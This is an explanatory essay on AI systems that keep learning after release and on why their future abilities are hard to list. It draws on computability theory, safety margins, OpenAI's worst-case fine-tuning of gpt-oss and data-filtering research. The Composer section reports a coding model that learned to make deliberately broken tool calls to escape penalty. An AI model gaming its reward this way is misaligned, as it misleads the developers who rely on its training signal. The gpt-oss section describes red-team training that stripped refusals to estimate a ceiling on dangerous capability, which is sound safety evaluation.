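# AI systems that keep learning after release: what can be said about abilities they do not yet have

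## How a released system can gain abilities that a snapshot does not show

Continual learning means that an AI system keeps changing through experience after its release. A chatbot that keeps notes about its user does this in a small way, as does a coding agent that saves a script it wrote and runs it again the following week. Continual learning matters mainly for testing. Before a release, developers and outside evaluators put a system through exams, practical tasks and simulated attacks, and they treat the results as a description of what it can do. If the system later learns, those results describe only a snapshot, which is the system as it was when tested, usually the model and its surrounding software. Predicting what the system may be able to do a year later takes more than these results, and researchers disagree about what to add. Some would add a safety margin to the test results,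 some would cap how much the system can learn, some would measure how well it learns or forecast how its learning will progress, and some doubt that any complete solution is available.

A capability is a task, or a class of tasks, that a system can do to a stated standard under stated conditions. For example, "Can it turn this file into a correct table within ten minutes, without help?" is specific enough to test, while "Can it read this file?" is too loose.

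### The parts of a released system

Most current systems are built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that set how strongly each unit in the network acts on the others. Training adjusts these numbers. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026 that developers normally fix the weights at release, so a user who praises an answer in a chat does not change them.

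A model's context is the text available to it when it produces an output, including the request, earlier turns of the conversation, documents and tool results. This text can change what the model does without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model that was not trained on a company's invoice codes may apply them correctly once the codebook is in its context. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated in-context learning in 2020, according to *Transformer*. By early 2026, several models could take in one to two million tokens (word fragments) of context, and two million tokens is the length of about 25 novels.

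An external store is anything the system can write to in one session and read in a later one, such as a folder of notes, a database or a set of saved programs. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools and runs the loop in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. OpenAI, describing one harness to developers, writes that prompting a model reaches only its "trained intelligence", while a computer environment lets the model run services, request data from other programs and produce spreadsheets.

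The harness also controls how much of the store reaches the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts every session with a fresh context. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, knowledge carries over through instruction files that the user writes and an "auto memory" of notes that Claude writes from the user's corrections and preferences. Anthropic says the harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that memory at the start of a session. Notes beyond that limit have no effect until something brings them into the context.

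### Four levels of change

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) classifies systems by which part of them experience can change. The classification lays the groundwork for a proposal to test and forecast the whole course of a system's learning. The paper defines a session as a stretch of interaction within one context window.

| Level | What experience changes | How long the change lasts |
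|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change |
| In-context | The contents of the context | Until the session ends |
| Storage-based | Files, notes or databases outside the model | Across sessions, until someone deletes the material |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or the way the system's parts connect | Across sessions, until someone restores an earlier version |

"Frozen" has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary talk about AI, where it describes any model whose weights stay fixed. In this scheme, a chatbot that can answer a follow-up question is not frozen, and one that remembers its user the next week is storage-based, even though its weights never change. A system can also fit more than one level. For example, most agents that keep files learn within a session too.

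Tool building belongs to the storage level, because an agent that writes a program and saves it for later has changed its store. Pacchiardi and colleagues also place file editors at this level, along with "skills", which are saved files of instructions that an agent consults for a particular kind of job. Self-modification, in which a system changes its own code, harness, learning rule or weights, belongs mostly to the parameter level. Pacchiardi and colleagues include in "parameters" the way the models inside a system connect, so an agent that rewrites its own architecture has changed its parameters even if its weights stay the same.

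Storage and self-modification are hard to separate in practice, because notes and harness code are both files, and an agent with a file editor may be able to change either. A reasonable test is what the file does. Editing a file that the harness gives the model to read counts as storage, while editing code that runs the agent's main loop counts as self-modification. The paper leaves out one-off fine-tuning (extra training that a user starts deliberately) and new versions from the developer, because neither is continuous adaptation to experience.

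The notation is short. Write z(s,t) for the system's state after turn t of session s. The state is everything in the system that experience can change: the current context, stored memories, saved tools, and in some systems the weights and code. The system then draws its output from a probability distribution that depends on the state and the new input:

p(output | z(s,t), input)

After each turn, an update mechanism produces the next state from the input, the output and any feedback from the environment, such as an error message or a correction. In a frozen system, the state z never changes, so z(s,t) = z(0,0) for every s and t. The same question then gets the same distribution of answers for every user, on the first day and the thousandth, and release testing relies on this. Once z can change, copies of the same release that serve different users diverge. The divergence also compounds, because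 an agent's output (a search, a command, a question to the user) helps determine what it receives next.

### A converter written on Monday

Suppose an agent has fixed weights, a harness that lets it run programs, and a folder that persists between sessions. On Monday morning, a user gives it a file from an old laboratory instrument and asks for the readings as a table within ten minutes. The agent has no information about the format, so it guesses, and the table is garbage. The user lets it continue. It inspects the bytes and checks its guesses against a page of known readings that the user types in. By the afternoon, it has a short program that converts the file correctly. It saves the program in the folder with a note on when to use it.

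On Tuesday, in a new session, the user supplies another file from the same instrument. The harness loads the note, and the agent runs the converter and produces a correct table within a minute. On Wednesday somebody empties the folder, and the agent fails again when it is given a third file and ten minutes.

The weights were the same on all three days. The lasting difference in z between Monday morning and Tuesday morning was the contents of the folder, and deleting those contents confirms that the success depended on them. A release-day test with an empty folder would have recorded a failure, which would have been an accurate result for the snapshot.

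A system's current ability is what it can do in its present state, and its reachable ability is what it could do from some state that experience could bring it to within a stated budget. On Monday morning, the ten-minute conversion was not current but was reachable with a budget of an afternoon of computing and a page of readings. It was current on Tuesday, and on Wednesday it was again only reachable.

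Whether an ability counts as current or reachable depends on the test conditions. If the user had allowed eight hours and supplied the readings at the start, the agent would have passed on Monday, because it would have written the converter as part of the task. With a generous time limit, some reachable abilities therefore count as current, but not those that require months of use or material that the testers do not have.

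An agent could also gain the ability to convert these files in other ways. If the user pastes the program into the chat, the agent can convert the files until the session ends. If a training run teaches the model the format, the ability is stored in the weights, and emptying the folder on Wednesday does not remove it. If someone copies the folder to a second agent built on the same model, that agent can convert the files at once, without repeating the first agent's work from Monday.

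Pacchiardi and colleagues would describe part of this differently. They reserve "capability" for proficiencies such as planning or help with chemical synthesis, and use "affordances" for the tools, permissions and connections that let a system act. By their definitions, a saved converter looks more like an affordance. The label makes little difference to someone who only wants to know whether the agent will read the file. It matters more for predicting how the agent will handle the next instrument, because a general improvement at decoding unknown formats would carry over, while a converter for one instrument probably would not.

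### What the weights and harness determine

If an agent's weights and harness both stay fixed, together they determine how likely each possible output is after any history. A history is every input the agent has received, every output it has produced, and every search result and error message, in order. The harness turns that history into a state, with a particular context and folder, and the weights turn the state and the next input into a probability for each possible output. In the example, it was therefore already true on Monday morning that an afternoon like the one that followed would make the agent very likely to succeed on Tuesday.

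Having the weights and harness does not give anyone a list of the abilities found across all those histories. Similarly, the rules of chess determine which positions are winning, but nobody can identify those positions just by reading the rules. To list the system's abilities, someone would have to check, for each task, whether any history within the budget leads to a state from which the system can do it. There are too many histories to try them all, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 different texts of only 1,000 tokens. That number alone does not prove that a list is impossible, because most of the texts are gibberish and a clever search would not have to try each one.

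Many histories also include material from outside the system. The converter needed a page of readings, and another ability might need a manual, a library of code, an expert's advice or the answers of a stronger model. The weights and harness determine what the system would do with a given manual, but not which manuals it will encounter or which will exist in a year. A list of reachable abilities therefore holds only for some range of surroundings, which the list's author has to specify.

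If experience can also change the weights or the code, the snapshot fixes only the starting point and the first update rule. Everything later depends on what the system encounters. If the system can edit the code that performs the updates, the update rule may itself change repeatedly. In principle, someone with the release-day files and the complete history, including every outside intervention and random draw, could still work out the system's later states. But release-day testers never ran the weights the system uses to answer a user in month six.

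### What is in use in late 2026

Change through stored memory is now common. ChatGPT has a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, that writes a memory from many past conversations for use in later ones. The first version dates from April 2025. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can build memories from what a person does on a Mac. MacStories reported in August 2026 that Codex saves these memories as plain text files on the user's machine, and the system later adds them to the prompt. Meta's Muse Wonder models have an "Active Memory" that keeps relevant information from one conversation to the next, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta unveils Muse Wonder AI models for complex professional tasks*.

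Personal agents work on a user's errands and projects for days at a time. OpenAI announced its agents, Dots, on September 29, 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that each has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and carries context between channels, so a user can begin a project in ChatGPT and continue it in Slack. OpenAI says Dots also learn from user feedback, which they could do by saving notes, without any change to the weights. Meta's rival agent, Muse, had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, but wide use is not evidence of large gains in ability. A memory full of preferences may change the tone of a user's emails and little else.

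Far fewer products use continual weight updates. The clearest case is Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and the product has been called Grok Build since November 30, as Engadget reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method. RL is reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the result and releases it if it finds no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up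 messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer is a borderline case of learning at the parameter level. Cursor runs one central model whose weights stay fixed between updates, so users get a rapid series of tested snapshots. User behaviour still shapes each snapshot, and the update rule has also changed. At first the pipeline discarded examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. Training then pushed Composer towards making deliberately broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those calls escaped any penalty. Jackson and colleagues changed the rule to penalise them, a correction that nobody could have found in the first version's weights.

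Other companies sell similar products to businesses. The startup Trajectory retrains open models on feedback from customers' own applications. Its users include Harvey and Rogo, for legal and financial work, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*. Noeri, which announced $110 million in funding in November 2026, offers a system that revises its own harness, skills, tools and sometimes weights, and sends every change to a person for approval.

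Systems whose weights change after release remain exceptions. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* reported on December 2, 2026 that the reasoning models enterprises use do not learn continuously from a company's undocumented know-how. The firm it profiles sells a remedy and so has a reason to stress this gap, but the description fits the general practice of fixing weights at release.

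Some research systems go further than released products in changing themselves. Google's Titans design, described in Transformer, attaches a small memory module that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, rewrites its own code. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reported that in November 2026 researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities had an open model directly edit some of its 27 billion weights, with training tools switched off. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so gains did not accumulate.

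## The view that no complete list of future abilities is possible

Even someone who has an agent's weights and harness would have to search a vast number of possible histories to list what the agent could come to do. On a stronger view, no amount of searching could complete the list. The argument comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a mechanical procedure can answer. An idealised language model with a memory it can write to is a universal computer, so the right experience would let it carry out any computation. No procedure can work out, for every such computer, what it will end up doing.

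### Universal machines

In the 1930s Alan Turing described an imaginary computer, now known as a Turing machine. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists generally accept, any calculation that follows a fixed procedure can run on some Turing machine.

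Turing also showed that a single machine can compute anything that any other Turing machine can, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains. This universal machine reads a coded description of another machine and that machine's input from its tape, then carries out the other machine's steps. A laptop approximates this, since it runs whatever program its owner installs.

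Universal machines can be tiny. In 2009 Neary and Woods published one, U15,2, that has 15 states and 2 symbols. Its whole table has 30 entries like this one: if the machine is in state A and reads a 0, it writes a 0, moves right and enters state B.

### A frozen language model with a memory

A language model on its own is not computationally universal. Because it accepts input of limited length, it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no external memory, when its randomness is switched off. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) proved that adding a read-write memory removes this limit for at least one existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM, without changing any of its 540 billion weights.

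The memory is a dictionary that stores values under names. A short program runs in a loop. It fetches the prompt stored under one reserved name, fills in any values the prompt refers to, and sends the text to the model. It then scans the output for assignments, such as an instruction to store a 1 in the current cell, and carries them out. One of these assignments stores the next prompt under the reserved name. The loop ends when the reserved name holds the word "halt".

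Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each of the 15 states of U15,2. Nearly all of the prompts end with a default result for when the head reads a 0, and a condition that replaces it when the head reads a 1. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 cases. Schuurmans ran all 29 through the model and got the correct output every time. The rest of the proof is by induction. At the start, the memory matches the tape, head position and state of U15,2. If it matches before a cycle and the model gives the correct output for that cycle's prompt, it also matches after the cycle, so it matches for as long as the loop runs.

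The proof is sound, but it uses very little of what the model does. A 29-line lookup table could replace Flan-U-PaLM in the loop without any loss. The behaviour was also brittle, since some other models failed and Schuurmans had to avoid conditions with an "else" branch because the answers were unreliable. Schuurmans kept the pattern-matching code that connects the model to the memory too simple to be universal by itself, but *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) still describes the need for it as a weakness. That later paper gets universality without external memory, from the ordinary process in which each token a model produces becomes part of its next input.

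Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a related result about prompts. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most language models. Qiu and colleagues showed that there is one transformer of finite size with the following property. For every computable function φ there is a finite prompt π(φ) such that, for every input x,

readout(generate(π(φ) · tokenize(x))) = φ(x)

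Here "tokenize" turns the input into tokens, "generate" is the transformer's whole output, including its intermediate steps, and "readout" extracts the answer. The same transformer can compute every computable function, using one prompt per function that works for all inputs. The transformer cannot have memorised all these functions, because it is finite and there are infinitely many of them. The prompt cannot contain all the answers either, because a finite prompt cannot hold infinitely many.

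The prompt contains a program for a simple machine with two tapes, with instructions such as "move left on tape A", "write 1 on tape B" or "if this cell holds 0, jump to instruction 12". The transformer writes out the run step by step, reconstructing the contents of the tapes at each point from the steps it has already written. This adds surprisingly little overhead. To compute a function that takes t steps on a Turing machine, the transformer writes on the order of t log t tokens, and its numerical precision has to grow only with the logarithm of the input length plus t.

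Qiu and colleagues built this transformer for the proof, so the theorem does not apply to Claude or GPT. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and unlimited room for intermediate steps. But a context of two million tokens holds about two million steps at most, which a phone's processor can run in a few milliseconds.

In both results, a person supplies the program. Universality guarantees that the system can run it, but neither proof gives any reason to expect the system to find it by itself. The agent that learned to read an old instrument's files took most of a day to find the converter and less than a minute to run it.

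### Why no procedure can predict them all

A tester might accept that the agent can compute anything computable given the right prompt or folder, and ask the narrower question of whether it will ever do a certain thing when it starts from one particular folder. Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, bears on this question. It states that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop, which is easy to check by reading it.

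The theorem rests on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a procedure H always gave the right answer. Then somebody could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if the program stops, and stops if it doesn't. Given its own text, D would stop exactly when it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

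Now suppose a company sells a checker that reads the full description of any agent, including its weights, harness and starting folder, and always answers correctly whether the agent will ever send a file to an outside server. A customer could use it as follows:

1. Take any program P and any input w, and put both in an agent's folder.
2. Set up the agent to work through P on w, a few steps per session, saving its place each time and sending nothing.
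3. Have the agent send a file if P ever stops.

This agent sends a file if and only if P stops on w. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem for every P and w, which is impossible, so the checker cannot exist. The same construction works for any behaviour that the agent would not otherwise show.

Schuurmans's proof implies that the result holds even among agents with the same weights and harness. One frozen model in one loop can simulate the universal machine U15,2, whose halting problem is undecidable even when only its tape varies. So no procedure can decide, for every starting memory of this idealised system, whether the loop will ever end.

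If an agent will eventually send a file, testers who run it for long enough will see it do so. However long they wait without seeing this, they cannot conclude that it never will, because it might still send one later. Testers can therefore keep adding to a list of observed behaviours, but they have no general method for telling when the list is complete.

Capabilities are even harder to confirm than single events. The ability to convert every file in a given format correctly, for example, covers an unlimited number of files. A companion theorem by Rice and Norman Shapiro implies that a general procedure can confirm a property of a program only if some finite sample of the program's behaviour guarantees it. No finite set of correct conversions guarantees that the next one will be correct, so no general procedure can confirm this ability.

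### Finite stores and deadlines

Real systems, unlike Turing machines, have finite memory. If everything that can change in a system fits into B bits, the system has at most 2^B states. If it is also deterministic and receives no input, then within 2^B steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat the same loop forever. A tester who ran it for that long would know everything it will ever do. If the system does receive input, the tester can list the states that each state could lead to under any possible input, then trace these transitions from the release-day state. The search ends because there are finitely many states and transitions. The question is therefore decidable in principle for a finite system.

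The search is infeasible in practice. Claude Code loads 25 kilobytes of notes at the start of a session, or about 200,000 bits, which can hold roughly 10^60,000 different contents. Even a 34-byte note has more possible contents than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). If an agent can rent more disk space, nobody can state its storage limit B on release day.

A time limit has the same effect as a finite memory. In a million steps, a machine can visit at most a million cells or so, even on an endless tape, and it can read only a limited amount of input. Whether an agent could pass a given test within a million steps is therefore also decidable in principle. Rice's theorem concerns what a program does over an unlimited run, so it doesn't apply to questions with a limit on time or memory, and any question about a reachable ability has such a limit. The remaining difficulty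 is the amount of computation the search requires. Some searches have shortcuts, but no known method is fast in every case.

A list of every possible output would not show what a model is able to do. Ordinary sampling gives every token at least a minute probability, so the list would include nearly everything, even a flawless converter that the agent typed out by luck. A useful assessment therefore has to consider how probable an output is.

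### What proofs about one system can establish

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it is still possible to know a great deal about one program. For example, a program that starts a counter at 0 and can only add 2 to it has infinitely many states if its memory is unlimited. It will still never show an odd number, because the counter starts even and every step keeps it even. A property that holds at the start and that every step preserves is called an invariant, and one short proof of an invariant covers every possible history.

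Schuurmans's own argument has this form. With only 29 checks, it establishes a fact about an endless run of a model with 540 billion weights, even though nobody understood most of the model's behaviour. Mathematicians also study such proofs for their own sake. In *Simplicity via Provability for Universal Prefix-free Turing Machines*, Calude (2009) proposed judging a universal machine's simplicity by whether one can prove its natural properties, such as its universality.

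Invariants are much easier to find in a released agent's harness than in its weights. Suppose all outgoing traffic passes through one piece of code that the agent cannot edit and that refuses every address except three. A proof about a few pages of code is then enough to show that the agent can send data only to those addresses, whatever its folder contains. The proof does not show whether the agent can write a convincing fraudulent letter, since that depends on the weights. If the agent can rewrite its own harness, the proof also has to cover every rewrite it could make.

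Developers can build a checker that works on any program, provided they let it err in one direction. It might report "may send files" whenever it fails to prove that the program never will. Such a checker never misses a program that sends files, but it raises false alarms, and its usefulness depends on how many. It would be worthless if it raised an alarm for every useful agent.

Even for a single system, it may be impossible to prove from a given set of axioms that it will never do something. For example, an agent could be built to search for a contradiction in a set of mathematical axioms strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic, and to send a file if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the agent will never send a file, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem this cannot be proved from the axioms themselves. This agent is contrived, as are the agents in the halting argument.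 They show that a perfect general checker is impossible, but not how hard it would be to analyse the agents that companies actually sell.

### Why "potentially able" needs a cost and a likelihood

Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Cognitive Development and Potential*, asks whether a universal machine could acquire any ability, speed aside, with the right education. It could acquire any ability that consists in computing something, because educating it can mean loading the right program. The same is true of U15,2, a universal machine whose table has 30 entries. If potential means only that some experience would produce the ability, a frontier model has no more potential than U15,2.

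Contrary to the no-list view, one can write a complete list of what a universal machine could potentially compute. Its only entry is "everything computable," so the list contains no information about the particular machine.

Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had worked on a more informative notion some years earlier. In a technical report, *Potential Properties of Turing Machines* (2012), they defined potential properties, especially universality and intelligence, for machines whether or not they interact with their surroundings. *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom* (2013), a journal article, starts from the observation that people usually judge animals, including humans, by what they could become. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe write that, in ordinary use, a potential ability refers to "how quick and likely" the process of attaining it is. They also point out how much potential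 depends on the environment distribution, which is the probability of each setting the machine might be in.

A simple way to write this idea down is

potential(a, c, D) = the probability that the system attains ability a at a cost of at most c, when its experience comes from D

where c can count time, data, computing or human help. With the cost unlimited and D free to include a teacher who already has the program, the value for a universal machine is 1 for every computable task. With a real budget and realistic surroundings, it can be anything from 0 to 1. For the agent with the instrument files, it might be 0.9 for an afternoon's work in an office where someone can type in a page of known readings, and 0.05 in an office where nobody can. The weights and harness are the same in both.

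A standard example from the theory of program length shows how much two universal machines can differ in the length of program they need for the same output. In it, a string s records the results of a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal machine almost certainly has no program for s much shorter than s itself, so the chance that random input makes it print s is around 1 in 2^1,000,000. The machine can be modified so that it prints s and stops if the first bit of input is 0, and otherwise runs as before on the remaining bits. The modified machine is still universal, since it can run any ordinary program with a 1 put in front. But the first random bit makes it print s with probability one half. Theorists often ignore such differences because one universal machine can imitate another with a fixed number of extra bits. The size of that number, however, may be all that matters to someone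 deciding whether a product is safe to release.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also distinguish permanent potentials from temporary ones. The agent's converter gave it a temporary ability, which lasted only until somebody emptied the folder. Experience can also destroy the capacity to acquire abilities later. Once the modified machine has read an initial 0, for example, no further input will make it imitate anything.

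Chris Wallace, a statistician and computer scientist at Monash University, conjectured that an individual who keeps accumulating information will, with probability 1, eventually lose universality. In *Universality Probability of a Prefix-Free Machine*, Barmpalias and Dowe (2012) considered a universal machine that reads an endless stream of coin tosses. They proved that, for every such machine, the probability of remaining universal after every toss is strictly between 0 and 1, so Wallace was wrong, but the loss is always possible. Coin tosses are a poor model of a working agent's experience, and these machines cannot erase what they have read. The result still counts against assuming that experience can only add to what a system might learn.

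Barmpalias and Dowe also report that deciding whether a machine of this kind is universal is harder than the halting problem. Even a method with access to the answer to every halting question could not decide universality in general. The no-list argument's premise that a given system is universal therefore has to be proved case by case, as Schuurmans did.

The dependence on surroundings supports the no-list view better than Rice's theorem does, because even unlimited computing power would not reveal what an agent will come across after release. But this kind of ignorance is ordinary, and engineers often handle it by stating the conditions under which a claim holds. A list of what an agent is likely to learn within a month of office work, without access to certain data, can be correct even if the agent would learn different things in another office. Writing such a list requires either estimates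 of the probability above, which measures of learning efficiency can help provide, or a limit on the learner's statistical capacity.

### Learning that never finishes

Another argument against a finite list is that some systems never finish learning. Two groups of researchers have defined what that means.

Abel and Precup (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, treat learning as a search through a set of base behaviours, each of which might be a fixed rule for what to do in each situation. As restated in *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), an agent stops learning if it eventually settles on one base behaviour permanently, and a continual learner is an agent that never settles. A continual reinforcement learning problem is then one in which the best agents are all continual learners.

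A continual learner need not have an endless supply of abilities. Suppose a delivery robot has two routes, one over a bridge and one around the lake. The bridge closes and reopens at unpredictable times, so the robot keeps switching routes for as long as it operates. If the base set consists of the two routes, the robot never stops learning, but the list of its abilities has only two entries and was complete on the first day. Whether the robot counts as a continual learner also depends on the choice of base set. If "take the bridge when it is open, otherwise go round" is itself a base behaviour, the same robot settled on it from the start and never learned anything. The definition does imply that any record of a continual learner's current behaviour will eventually go out of date, however late the test. An endless list of abilities would also require an endless base set and an agent that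 keeps reaching new parts of it.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, come closer to describing a system whose abilities no list could cover. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable. Output is novel if it keeps getting harder to predict after the observer stops studying the system. It is learnable if studying more of the earlier output helps the observer predict what comes next. A stream of random digits is not learnable, because studying past digits doesn't help predict the next one. A program that prints the multiplication table is no longer novel once the observer has worked out the rule. Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, and that the ingredients for systems that are open-ended to a human observer already existed in 2024.

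Suppose the observer is a tester who writes a list in June of what they have learned about the system so far. Novelty means that this list describes the system less and less well as the months pass, and that no later edition is final. Learnability means that each edition is still better than the last because it draws on more observation, so the definition supports keeping a dated list and revising it. A closed, deterministic system with finite memory must eventually repeat itself, so endless novelty requires growing memory or new material from outside.

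Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness by outputs, but new outputs do not always require new abilities. An agent that keeps producing new proofs may be using the same few techniques each time, and then one line on a list of abilities covers all the proofs. If the agent keeps inventing techniques, each of which makes further ones possible, the list has to keep growing. A tester would need to look at how the agent reached its proofs to tell which is happening.

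## The view that a tested snapshot is enough, given a margin and limits on change

A more practical view is that a developer doesn't need a complete list of a system's future abilities to decide whether to release it. The decision usually depends on a few dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and on whether the system could gain one of them before its next test. Large AI developers mostly work this way. They try to get the best possible performance out of the snapshot, allow a margin for what they missed, and test again when the system has changed enough.

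Elicitation means using better prompts, tools or extra training to bring out this best performance. It can imitate later learning, because testers can give a system in a few weeks some of the experience that users would give it over months. For example, the agent with the instrument files would probably have written its converter during testing if testers had given it enough time and the page of known readings.

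The resulting statement has this form: the system is below threshold X after budget Y of elicitation, and the result is valid until the system has changed by more than Z. Suppose E(Y) is the best score that testers reached on a dangerous task with budget Y, and m is the margin. The developer accepts the system if

E(Y) + m < X

and the result lapses once d(z, z0) > Z, where z0 is the state that the testers examined, z is the present state, and d is some measure of the distance between them.

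E(Y) is only a lower bound on what the system can do, since a more skilful tester might have got more out of the same budget. Deciding whether to release the system requires an upper bound, so the margin has to cover both what the testers missed and what the system may learn before it reaches the limit Z.

### How much later improvements have added

An early attempt to put numbers on the margin came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training and converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose a model trained with computing power C reaches a certain score with the help of a new technique, and a model without the technique would need computing power C′ to reach the same score. Then

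compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

In one case, a model with 6 billion weights beat one with 175 billion on school maths problems because a separately trained checker picked the best of the smaller model's 100 candidate answers. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, so the checker improved the smaller model's results more than a 26-fold increase in training computing would have.

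| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | The same |
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
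| Having a checker choose among 100 answers | Over 26 on school maths | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent that plans, remembers and reviews its mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and many improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They suggested that developers keep a "safety buffer" by turning on protective measures at ability levels somewhat below those they consider hazardous.

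The figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warn that the inventors of a technique may have reported the benchmarks that favoured it. The gains can also be very narrow. Training GPT-3 on human instructions and ratings improved its ability to follow instructions as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but it brought no gain on many other language tests.

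Gains from several techniques do not simply multiply, either. The developers of AlphaCode, a system that solves programming problems, added six techniques one after another, and some left the score unchanged or lowered it slightly. All six together were worth about a sixfold increase. Davidson and colleagues left open how large the total could become as models grow and researchers combine more methods.

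Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included a margin in similar units. The company wanted its tests to give warning while a model would still need six times its "effective compute" to reach a dangerous level. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing.) If the 2023 estimates are roughly right, one new technique could use up that margin on the tasks it suits. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions, and it considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

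### OpenAI's attempt to find the worst case

A developer can justify a smaller margin if its testers have tried hard to make the system dangerous. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b this way in 2025 before publishing its weights. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep training them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The weights of an open-weight model, like those of a continual learner, can therefore change after testing.

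Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could do a lot of extra training on an existing model but could not build a comparable one from scratch. They took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's own training methods to make versions of gpt-oss that performed as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The threshold was OpenAI's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

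In biology, scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored below OpenAI's o3 model on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about the same as o3 on tests run with the non-profit SecureBio. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold. In cybersecurity, the improvement on professional-level competition problems was within the margin of error. No version completed any exercise on simulated networks without hints from the testers.

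OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either domain. This conclusion fills in the blanks in the first half of the statement. It is much more informative than a test of the released weights alone, because the released model refused to answer some of the biology questions.

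Wallace and colleagues explain why the true ceiling might be higher. Their training sets were small and covered some skills poorly, their harness was simple, and they did not try to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also left out self-improvement, a third category that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model to be far from the threshold and thought extra training of this kind was unlikely to help much.

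A model that keeps learning may also overcome some of the failures found in testing. Many of the failures in cybersecurity were general, such as misjudging how long a tool would run before timing out, or giving up on a promising approach. An agent with a folder for notes might record the time limit and avoid that mistake in the next session. Wallace and colleagues also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of the professional set. Each of those tries starts from the same state, so the estimate does not show how many tries an agent would need if it could keep notes on its failures.

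### Models that never learned the dangerous material

Testers can also measure how much training it takes to teach a model something its developer deliberately left out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the full training data and others on data from which they had removed documents that might relate to biological weapons. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. On the harder of two tests of biological knowledge, in which a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, but their general knowledge did not suffer.

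O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training. Earlier researchers had usually been able to undo such safeguards within a few hundred steps.

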